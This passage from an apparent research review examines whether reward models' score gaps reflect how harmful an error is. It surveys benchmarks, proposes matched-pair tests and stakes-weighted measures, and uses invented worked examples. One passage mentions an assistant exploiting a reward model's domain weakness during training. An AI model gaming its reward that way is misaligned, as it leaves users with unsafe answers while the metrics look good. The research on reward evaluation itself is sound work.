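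Ties makes up a sixth of the overall RewardBench 2 score. Models that do well elsewhere can do poorly on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, scored 92.1% on spotting off-topic answers but 67.2% on Ties. Thies and colleagues left Ties out of their calibration test because its questions don't have a single best answer.

### Benchmarks with other measures

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Part of it tests whether reward models can recognize correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and code. The rest uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, the website now called LM Arena, where people compared responses from 20 language models. For these votes, the benchmark reports several measures:

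| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The reward model's choice and the voter's choice for each pair of responses |
| Spearman and Kendall correlation | The order in which the reward model and the voters rank the 20 language models |
| Row-wise Pearson correlation | How often each language model beats each of the others, according to the reward model and the voters |
| Separability | How many pairs of language models the reward model can confidently tell apart |
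| Confidence agreement | Whether its confident rankings of language models match the voters' |
| Brier score | The squared error in its predictions of which language model wins |

Except for accuracy, these measures assess how well a reward model ranks language models over many prompts. They are less sensitive to mistakes on individual responses, including dangerous ones, because mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out when averaged over thousands of pairs. On hard prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with voters only 56.6% of the time, less often than a baseline that apparently just favors long responses (59.8%). But its ranking of the 20 language models had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the baseline.

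"Confidence" in these measures means confidence about which language model is better, not that the reward model gives wide score gaps to important pairs.

*WildReward* (2026) uses the score gap as a measure of confidence. It converts each gap d into a probability σ(a·d + b), with a and b fitted on half of the test data, and checks the probabilities on the other half. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers kept only pairs with wider and wider gaps. This is evidence that a model is more often right when the gap is wide, but it can be right about a trivial difference as easily as about an important one.

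Recent benchmarks that test new abilities still mostly measure whether reward models rank responses correctly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four responses to each question in different styles, along with prompts that each call for one of the styles. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a real weakness, but most of the mistakes would only give a user an answer in the wrong tone.

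### Choosing pairs on which gaps disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, use the size of score gaps to choose the test items. They first rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest score in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B, they then look for the pairs of responses with the largest value of

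|gap according to A − gap according to B|.

If reward model A scores the first response 0.6 higher and reward model B scores the second 0.1 higher, the discrepancy is 0.7. The study compared ten reward models this way, taking the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancies for each of the 45 possible pairings of models. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response in each of the 450 pairs was better.

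This ranking differed greatly from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which did poorly on PPE's hard prompts, came first and agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Puri and Prakash used to score harmful advice, came last with 24.9%. Some of these differences may be due to the judge, since PPE used human votes and Claude's judgments may differ from people's.

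The rescaling could also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives one response an extremely low score, all its other rescaled gaps become small. The most disputed pairs would then mostly be those where the other model's gaps are very large, and the other model is more likely to be right about those.

This method could find pairs of responses that two reward models rank in the same order but with very different score gaps. For example, model A might score a response with the correct dose 0.8 above one with a wrong dose, while model B scores it only 0.1 above. But Claude judges only which response is better, so such a pair would count equally for both models. There seem to have been few such pairs. The ten models' rates of agreement with Claude average 49.9%, about what we would expect if the two models in each matchup nearly always chose opposite responses. To use the method to study stakes,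 researchers would have to keep the pairs that both models rank in the same order and ask an expert which model's gap was closer to the right size.

### How well accuracy predicts human preference after training

Benchmarks would be more informative about stakes if assistants trained with high-scoring reward models made fewer serious mistakes, but the studies of what happens after training measure other outcomes.

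Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. They then trained the copies on these pairs with DPO. People on Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on responses from the trained models and a few other models.

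Accuracy on the human votes predicted the trained models' popularity better than any other measure. Spearman and Kendall correlations between rankings of language models had almost no predictive value. Among these top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with slightly worse results.

The benchmark's overall correlation with popularity was 0.77. With only nine reward models, that is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared dozens of combinations of measure and type of prompt. The trained models also had fairly similar Arena scores, ranging from 1172 to 1216, so people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly lower than the original Llama model.

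The experiment couldn't show whether the size of score gaps matters, because the training data recorded only which response was chosen and which was rejected. A reward model that ranked the responses the same way, but with all its scores multiplied by 10 or with tiny gaps on dangerous errors, would have produced the same data and the same assistant.

A preference rate also can't reveal most failures to account for stakes. Suppose two assistants are equally popular until one starts recommending a tenfold overdose for a child in one conversation out of 1,000. If voters noticed the error every time, its win rate would fall from 50% to 49.95%, or by about a third of a point on the Arena scale, while the margins of error in this experiment were about 10 points either way. If voters didn't notice the overdose, the win rate might not fall at all. Frick and colleagues also excluded conversations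 that a moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful, which is sensible for a public dataset but probably removes some of the highest-stakes prompts.

In their results, a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted popularity somewhat better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This suggests that averages can hide important weaknesses. Their suggested explanation is that the assistant can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training.

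### Accuracy and other training outcomes

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their results on this task. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well a reward model makes this kind of selection, at least when every correct answer counts equally.

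Benchmark accuracy was a much poorer guide to performance after reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, very inaccurate reward models gave bad results. But among reward models well matched to the assistant being trained, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all led to similar performance, between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tests. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than the assistant did, and training with it raised performance only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results with PPO.

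Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, could measure the lost reward directly because they used an artificial setup. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn played the part of the true reward, and the researchers trained assistants on the other nine. They measured success by

One measure of an imperfect reward model divides the gain in true reward from training on it by the gain in true reward from training on the true reward model.

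If the true reward starts at 1 and rises to 5 with the true model but only to 3 with an imperfect one, the ratio of the gains is 2/4, or 0.5.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Assistants trained on equally accurate reward models could still get quite different results. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two predicted the outcome slightly better.

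Wen and colleagues explain why one might expect accuracy to be enough. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, both normally distributed, with noise of the same size everywhere. Accuracy then determines how much of an apparent improvement is real:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of an apparent improvement that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

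With 75% accuracy, a response that scores 2 points above average would be only 1 point better than average in true reward. The experiments didn't always follow this pattern, so the errors probably weren't all of this simple kind. The pattern also wouldn't hold for a reward model that is accurate about recipes but unreliable about medicines. Its overall accuracy could be high even if most of the apparent improvements in its scores for medical answers were noise.

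In the same experiments, expected calibration error correlated only weakly with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n selection and 0.06 for PPO). This is only weak evidence that the size of score gaps doesn't matter, because best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of scores, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so rescaling the gaps would have affected them less than usual.

### Errors that harm training and errors that harm people

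Shang and colleagues argue that some ranking errors damage training more than others. They propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, where "harm" means slowing or misdirecting the assistant's optimization, not harm to people.

Let V be the average score that the reward model gives to the assistant's own responses to a prompt. Ordinary accuracy counts an item as right if

highest rejected score < chosen score.

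Harm-aware accuracy counts it as right if

highest rejected score < the larger of the chosen score and V.

Suppose the average score, V, is 3. If a reward model gives a response with the right dose a score of 1 and a response with the wrong dose a score of 2, it has ranked them incorrectly, but both scores are below average. Training will generally make both responses less likely, so harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error. If the response with the wrong dose instead scores 4, training may make it more likely, so the error counts.

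Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were all below 0.4 and some were negative. They were much lower than those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the 13 reward models differed in many ways besides the amount of noise in their labels. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings contain too little information about the true reward for any measure based on them to predict training results reliably. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training set.

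Their theory also suggests that the most useful score gap for training may be wider than the true difference in value between two responses. If an assistant often gives a mediocre response and rarely gives the best one, training can get stuck on the mediocre one for a long time. Scoring the mediocre response lower than it deserves can make training faster.

Errors that barely affect training can also seriously harm users. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect on training, and they call such errors benign. A response that recommends a fatal dose may be improbable enough to qualify if the assistant gives it once in 100,000 conversations. If the reward model fails to penalize that response, training will proceed almost exactly as it would have with the correct score, and a widely used assistant will keep recommending the fatal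 dose to some users.

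## How to test whether score gaps track stakes

A test of whether score gaps track stakes compares the gaps with an independent measure of harm, using pairs of responses on which raters agree equally often. Researchers have already built most of its components for other purposes.

### Stakes labels from physicians

Raters' preferences and offers of money don't reflect errors the raters miss, so the labels should come from experts who grade what would happen if someone acted on each response.

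*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides grades like this for 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. It lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, and three physicians separately rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost.

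The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions that the physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe. This rule prevents one alarmed rater from deciding the label, but it could downgrade a danger that only one specialist recognizes.

These grades are useful for testing reward models because each one applies to a particular action. If one response recommends an urgent referral and the other leaves it out, the grade for the referral measures the stakes of that difference. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on the cases, omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. A test that only adds false statements to responses would therefore miss the most common kind of severe error.

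The grades rank harms by severity but don't measure how many times worse one harm is than another. Wu and colleagues count mild, moderate and severe harms as 1, 8 and 24 when calculating an overall score. They chose these weights because the resulting ranking of AI systems was stable, so the weights are not evidence that physicians consider one severe harm as bad as 24 mild ones.

### Stakes labels from language models

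Physicians are expensive, and many high-stakes questions have nothing to do with medicine. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used a language model to grade harm instead. They describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer risky requests as fully as is safe, where earlier models would either comply or refuse. The grader rated unsafe responses on a scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is:

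| Level | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst outcome is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst outcome is moderate, but unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst outcome is moderate, with a real chance of happening |
| High | The worst outcome is severe, or moderate harm is likely |

These ratings come close to measuring expected stakes. The grader didn't see OpenAI's content policy, so the ratings are less likely to measure only how clearly a response broke a rule. But four levels are too few to test proportionality, since "high" could cover both a probable broken wrist and a possible mass poisoning. The prompts also mostly concern misuse, such as requests for help with crime, rather than honest mistakes about doses or deadlines.

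The same paper describes a reward that takes severity into account. One model scores a response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. Suppose a safe response and three unsafe ones all have a helpfulness score of 0.9. The safe response has a safety score of 1, a minor violation has 0.7, and a serious and a catastrophic violation both have 0. The reward gaps between the safe response and the others are 0.27, 0.9 and 0.9. The gap grows from the minor violation to the serious one, but it can't grow further for the catastrophic one because the serious violation already has the lowest possible safety score.

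### UtilityBench

Lei and colleagues get a finer scale by asking for comparisons. UtilityBench contains 15,000 questions from existing tests in areas such as medicine, law and coding. Language models used a method called best-worst scaling, picking from each set of four questions the one for which a wrong answer would have the greatest consequences if an ordinary adult relied on it, and the one for which it would have the least.

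Two inexpensive models judged each set of four. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and if there was still no majority, two models from a more expensive group also judged it. The judges came from seven model families, which reduces the influence of any one developer's training. Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, which gives each question i a value ηᵢ, and converted this value to a cost:

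cost of a wrong answer to question i = 2 · exp(ηᵢ − median η).

The median cost is therefore 2, where a correct answer is worth 1. The mean is 5.1, and costs range from 0.07 to 104.7.

The order of these stakes estimates is more trustworthy than their ratios. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of two estimates equals the odds that a judge calls the first question more consequential than the second. The highest estimate is about 1,480 times the lowest, so judges would almost never rank those two the other way round, but an error on one isn't necessarily 1,480 times as bad as an error on the other. Every judge might agree that a broken leg is worse than a bruise and that a death is worse than a broken leg, but we can't tell from this agreement how many broken legs are as bad as a death. A large gap on this scale, as in a reward model's scores, can reflect strong agreement rather than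 a large difference in stakes.

To check the order, 25 graduate students made the same kind of choice for 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ranking. Lei and colleagues then shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71. The agreement therefore wasn't only due to both rankings placing medical questions above trivia. The students weren't experts, so their agreement with the models is evidence that the two rank seriousness similarly, but not that either ranking reflects actual harm.

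Lei and colleagues used the costs to evaluate 20 language models. Models should decline to answer half of the questions, which have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses points equal to the question's cost, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2 points. The overall measure, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when models are more confident in their more valuable responses. In the main comparison, "confidence" meant only whether the model answered or refused.

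| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

Of the 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly but had a lower UtilityAUC than most. Lei and colleagues take such results as evidence that accuracy misses differences in consequences. The table suggests a simpler explanation for much of the pattern: some models answer questions they should refuse. Recalculating UtilityAUC with the same cost for every question would show how much differences in cost contribute to the pattern.

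The benchmark can't test a reward model as it stands, because it assigns costs to questions rather than to differences between responses. Researchers could adapt the method by showing judges four pairs of responses and asking them to pick the pair where it matters most which response the user gets, and the pair where it matters least. Experts could then set the ratios by directly estimating, in a few cases, how much worse one outcome is than another.

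### Checking labels against what people do

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen et al., 2026) grades 300 software problems by how much damage a wrong fix would do. Cosmetic faults are graded low, contained malfunctions medium, and silent data corruption or security holes high. A language model assigned the labels after seeing each problem and its correct fix.

They then checked which of the real fixes the software's maintainers had backported, meaning copied into older versions that people still use. Maintainers sometimes do this with important fixes, and they had done it for 8% of the fixes labeled low, 21% of those labeled medium and 42% of those labeled high. Part of this pattern arises because some projects backport much more than others, and a comparison of high-consequence fixes with the rest within each project was not statistically significant. The check is still valuable because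 backporting a fix takes extra work, whereas assigning a label takes almost no effort. For household advice, a similar check might compare stakes labels with poison centers' records of which accidents send people to hospital.

### Pairs that differ only in stakes

Good labels aren't enough if high-stakes pairs also differ from low-stakes pairs in other ways. A researcher can deal with this by putting the same error into a trivial setting and a grave one:

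| Error | Trivial setting | Grave setting |
|---|---|---|
| A decimal point moves one place | Food coloring for icing | Liquid medicine for a toddler |
| A date is a week late | A book club meeting | The deadline for appealing an eviction |
| A step is missing | Letting dough rest | Switching off the power before replacing a socket |

In the last row, a harmless sentence of the same length should replace the missing step. The two responses should otherwise be worded as similarly as the settings allow, because length, style and the distance between the model's internal representations can all affect score gaps.

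The prompt should contain the correct information. For example, the user could paste in the label from the medicine bottle and ask for simpler instructions. Raters can then check the dose without medical knowledge, which makes it easier to get equal agreement in both settings. The reward model also needs these facts in the prompt, because otherwise a wider gap for the medicine might only mean that the model is more accurate about medicine than about icing.

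He and colleagues provide a precedent for changing only the setting. They took 100 of the software problems and asked two language models to rate the severity of a failure from 0 to 100 in four kinds of software:

| Setting | Average severity, DeepSeek | Average severity, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Personal hobby project | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Internal business tool, with human review | 26.2 | 28.4 |
| Payment service | 50.6 | 34.2 |
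| Safety-critical industrial control system | 64.7 | 42.5 |

The programming problem is the same in every row, but the stakes vary considerably. A researcher could have a reward model score the same pair of fixes four times, changing only the sentence that describes the software, and check whether the score gap widens as the stakes rise.

A wider gap could still have another cause, because the reward model might give more extreme scores whenever a prompt sounds serious. To rule this out, each setting also needs a pair of correct responses that differ only in warmth. In this invented example, the model fails the test:

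| Difference between the responses | Gap in the trivial setting | Gap in the grave setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold error in the amount | 3.0 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| Less friendly tone | 0.5 | 1.6 | +1.1 |

Changing the topic from icing to medicine widens both gaps by nearly the same amount, although the less friendly response is no more dangerous about medicine than about icing. Only the 0.1 difference between the two increases could reflect the stakes of the error.

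### Matching agreement

Raters may read more carefully when a child's health is involved, so the researcher has to measure agreement separately for each pair. Agreement is hardest to measure when it is nearly complete. If 20 out of 20 raters prefer the correct dose, the true preference probability could easily be 90% or 99.9%, which correspond to score gaps of 2.2 and 6.9.

The standard error of the log odds is about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of raters and p is the share who prefer the better response. With 100 raters, it is about 0.23 when p is 75% and about 1.0 when p is 99%, so pairs with moderate agreement give a more precise test. A researcher could produce such pairs by limiting raters' reading time, which would make the error in the worse response harder to notice in both settings.

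### How wide the range of stakes should be

A test with a narrow range of stakes can be misleading. He et al. compared giving extra computing to the hardest problems with giving it to those where failure would do the most harm. In one experiment, they assigned penalties for failure to 150 mathematics problems independently of difficulty, then varied how much larger the penalty was for high-stakes problems than for low-stakes ones. The table shows how much lower the total penalty was when the high-stakes problems got the extra computing than when the hardest ones did.

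| High cost divided by low cost | Reduction in total cost | How often putting stakes first won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.3% | 0% |
| 3 | −18.4% | 0% |
| 10 | −6.5% | 26% |
| 30 | +3.2% | 62% |
| 100 | +11.5% | 76% |
| 1,000 | +20.2% | 84% |

The better strategy changes between a tenfold and a thirtyfold difference in stakes. A study that stopped at tenfold would have suggested that stakes hardly matter for this decision. In the same experiment with questions about company finances, putting stakes first did slightly better at every ratio, even when all the stakes were equal. Extra computing barely improved the answers to those questions, so neither strategy could gain much.

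The mathematics result is informative because the stakes were assigned independently of difficulty, so difficulty can't explain any effect of stakes. A researcher could test reward models in a similar way by randomly setting an invoice in the prompt to $40 or $4 million. The stakes should vary by a factor of at least 100, since a fatal dose is presumably far more than 100 times as serious as a typo.

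### Measuring the size of gaps

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to measure how well a model has learned preference strength. For two randomly chosen items X and X′, let u be their true utility and û the model's prediction. The measure compares

ΔU = |u(X) − u(X′)| and ΔÛ = |û(X) − û(X′)|

over many pairs, using the ordinary correlation coefficient:

PDC = Cov(ΔU, ΔÛ) / √(Var(ΔU) · Var(ΔÛ)).

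A PDC of 1 means the predicted differences rise in a straight line with the true ones, and 0 means no linear relationship. Doubling all the scores, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on which item the model ranks higher. In a simulation with 1,000 items, Kaufmann and colleagues reversed the direction of more and more predicted differences, and the PDC stayed at its maximum. When they shuffled the sizes of the differences instead, the PDC fell towards 0. Calibration error got worse in both cases, so that measure can't distinguish mistakes about order from mistakes about size.

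To apply the PDC to stakes, a researcher would replace ΔU with the stakes of each pair and compare only responses to the same prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets rarely contain true utilities. They suggest substituting a Bradley-Terry model trained on a much larger dataset, but that wouldn't work here because the model's score gaps would mainly measure agreement.

The PDC ignores which response scores higher. This is reasonable when accuracy is reported separately, but it is a serious drawback when testing whether gaps track stakes. If a reward model scores a fatal dose far above a safe one, the absolute gap is wide and the stakes are high, so the pair counts as a success under the PDC. A correlation that uses the signed gap, positive when the better response scores higher, avoids this problem.

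### An example with four pairs

The simplest way to include stakes in a benchmark is stakes-weighted accuracy:

stakes-weighted accuracy = total stakes of the correctly ranked pairs / total stakes of all pairs.

The four pairs below are invented. Agreement is the share of raters who prefer the response that experts consider better. A negative gap means the reward model scores the worse response higher.

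| Difference between the responses | Agreement | Stakes | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 99% | 1 | 4.4 |
| Wrong dose | 99% | 100 | 4.7 |
| Tone | 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Subtle drug interaction | 55% | 80 | −0.1 |

The model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Its stakes-weighted accuracy is (1 + 100 + 1)/182, or 56%, because the pair it gets wrong has 80 of the 182 units of stakes.

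The next table also shows what would happen if the model were badly wrong about the drug interaction, with a gap of −4.7 instead of −0.1.

| Measure | Gap of −0.1 | Gap of −4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Stakes-weighted accuracy | 56% | 56% |
| Correlation of gaps with agreement | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Correlation of signed gaps with stakes | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Correlation of absolute gaps with stakes | 0.11 | 0.62 |

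The original gaps track agreement almost perfectly and stakes hardly at all. The larger error makes the model much more dangerous, yet the correlation based on absolute gaps rises from 0.11 to 0.62. Stakes-weighted accuracy doesn't change, because it counts a mistake the same however large the gap is. A study should therefore report both stakes-weighted accuracy and a measure based on signed gaps.

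### Separating stakes from agreement

Gaps may correlate with stakes only because raters agree more about dangerous responses. With enough pairs, a researcher can separate the effects of stakes and agreement with a regression:

standardized gap = a + b · ln(stakes) + c · ln(p/(1 − p)) + controls + error.

The standardized gap is the signed score gap divided by the standard deviation of that model's gaps, and p is again the share of raters who prefer the better response. The controls include differences in length, formatting and confident wording, as well as the distance between the two responses in the model's internal representation.

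The coefficient b measures how sensitive the score gap is to stakes. Multiplying stakes by 10 while holding everything else fixed widens the gap by 2.3·b standard deviations. If the reward model follows agreement exactly, b is zero. Agreement enters the formula as log odds because calibrated score gaps are on that scale. With plain percentages, the regression might attribute to stakes an effect that comes from small differences in agreement near 100%.

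Errors in measuring agreement cause the same problem. Suppose 95% of raters notice a typo, 99.5% notice a dangerous dose, and a sample of 20 raters happens to be unanimous about both. The two pairs then enter the regression with equal agreement, so the wider score gap for the dose looks like an effect of stakes. Using more raters per pair or choosing pairs with moderate agreement would help.

Four pairs are too few for this regression, but the first two in the example match on agreement, so they can be compared directly. The dose has 100 times the stakes of the spelling error, but its gap is only 0.3 wider, or 0.15 for each tenfold increase in stakes. If gaps were proportional to stakes, the dose's gap would be 440. The 0.3 difference might not even be real, since in earlier work, retraining a reward model on the same data in a different order changed one wide gap by about 1. Where possible,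 a researcher should train several copies of the model and average their gaps.

A researcher can use the logarithm of stakes to test whether gaps grow with stakes at all. To test whether gaps are proportional to stakes, they would use the stakes themselves and check whether gaps double when stakes double.

### Trying different weights

Calculating stakes-weighted accuracy requires converting expert grades such as mild, moderate and severe into numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide which reward model looks better. Suppose a test has two trivial pairs and two grave pairs. Model A ranks both trivial pairs and one grave pair correctly, while model B ranks only the two grave pairs correctly.

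| Weight of a grave pair, if a trivial pair counts as 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | 55% | 90% |

Model B is better if a grave error is more than twice as bad as a trivial one. Reporting the weight at which the ranking changes is more helpful than defending one set of weights, because most readers can say whether a wrong dose is more than twice as bad as a typo, even if they can't say how many times worse it is.

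In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) ran this kind of check on AI systems that answer questions about medical images. They sorted question types into three levels of harm and tried three sets of weights. The table shows how much of the weighted workload a clinic could ideally accept without review, with a weighted error rate of at most 20%. BICR and average token likelihood are two estimates of a system's confidence in its answer, and SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench are two sets of test questions.

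| Test and confidence measure | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, BICR | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE, average token likelihood | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench, BICR | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench, average token likelihood | 10.9% | 12.0% | 12.4% |

Changing the weights barely affected the ranking of confidence measures, but it did change the percentages. On SLAKE, the percentages fell by roughly half because the systems answered about 79% of the least harmful questions correctly and only 43% of the most harmful ones. On GMAI-MMBench, the systems did better on the more harmful questions, so heavier weights raised the percentages. Khanmohammadi and colleagues drafted the harm levels with a language model and no clinician validated them, so the figures are better evidence about the effect of weights than about clinical risk.

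In He and colleagues' main experiment, allocating compute by predicted consequence beat both random choice and choosing the hardest problems under all five sets of weights tested. It reduced cost by 17.7% to 29.9% compared with choosing the hardest problems. In both studies, the ranking of methods was much more stable than the size of the benefit.

A result can also be stable for reasons unrelated to label quality, so a useful check has to vary something the result depends on. *MedPRMBench* tests how sensitive its severity scores are to their weights, but its published severity levels come from a separate rule that doesn't use those weights. Changing the weights therefore can't change the levels.

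### Disagreement about stakes

One objection is that the test measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels, since people disagree about which errors are serious. He et al. found that language models also disagree widely. DeepSeek put 54.7% of the study's software problems in the most serious class, while Qwen put only 14.7% there, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18).

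Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between classes. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with DeepSeek's, the order of the main strategies stayed the same. But on a second set of software problems, DeepSeek called most failures serious, and prioritizing serious problems became no better than choosing at random. Labels can't distinguish between pairs when nearly everything is in one class. Best-worst scaling avoids this difficulty because judges must pick one item as the most serious and one as the least.

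*AI Harmonics* (2025) describes a method for ranking categories of AI harm. Its rankings hardly changed when the researchers randomly altered the order of severity levels up to five times, which they take as evidence that the method can cope with disagreement between groups of people. But the rankings may have been stable because they don't depend very much on severity. A test of whether score gaps track stakes should give a clearly different result when someone completely shuffles the stakes labels, so this kind of stability would be a bad sign in such a test.

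Matched pairs are the best answer to the objection because they require little agreement about stakes. People may disagree about whether a missed appeal deadline is worse than a mild overdose, but hardly anyone thinks that ten times too much food coloring is as bad as ten times too much medicine. If score gaps are no larger for the higher-stakes error in pairs like this, disagreement about exact weights can't be used to defend the claim that gaps track stakes.

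Labels should also specify whose stakes they cover. An expert could grade harm to the user and harm to other people separately, and the researcher could run the regression once with each set of grades. A reward model might have large score gaps for advice that endangers the user but small ones for advice that endangers a neighbor, a difference that a combined grade would hide.

A language model used to grade stakes may share training data or biases with the reward model. If both react to alarming words, score gaps would rise with the stakes grades even if neither tracked real harm. Comparing the results with expert grades on some of the pairs would help detect this.

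### Different score scales

Correlations and stakes-weighted accuracy don't depend on a reward model's units. The regression removes the units by dividing each model's gaps by their standard deviation, which should be computed on the same pairs for every model. If one model's standard deviation came from easy pairs and another's from hard ones, identical behavior could produce different coefficients.

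Dividing by a constant can't undo a transformation that stretches some gaps more than others. Suppose a developer squeezes all scores into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. Every pair keeps its order, but a gap between scores of 6 and 9 almost disappears, while a gap between −1 and 1 stays fairly wide. The original and squeezed scores would get different results on the test, as they should, because a training method that uses gap sizes would also treat them differently. The test should therefore use the scores as they enter training, after any clipping, squeezing or normalization.
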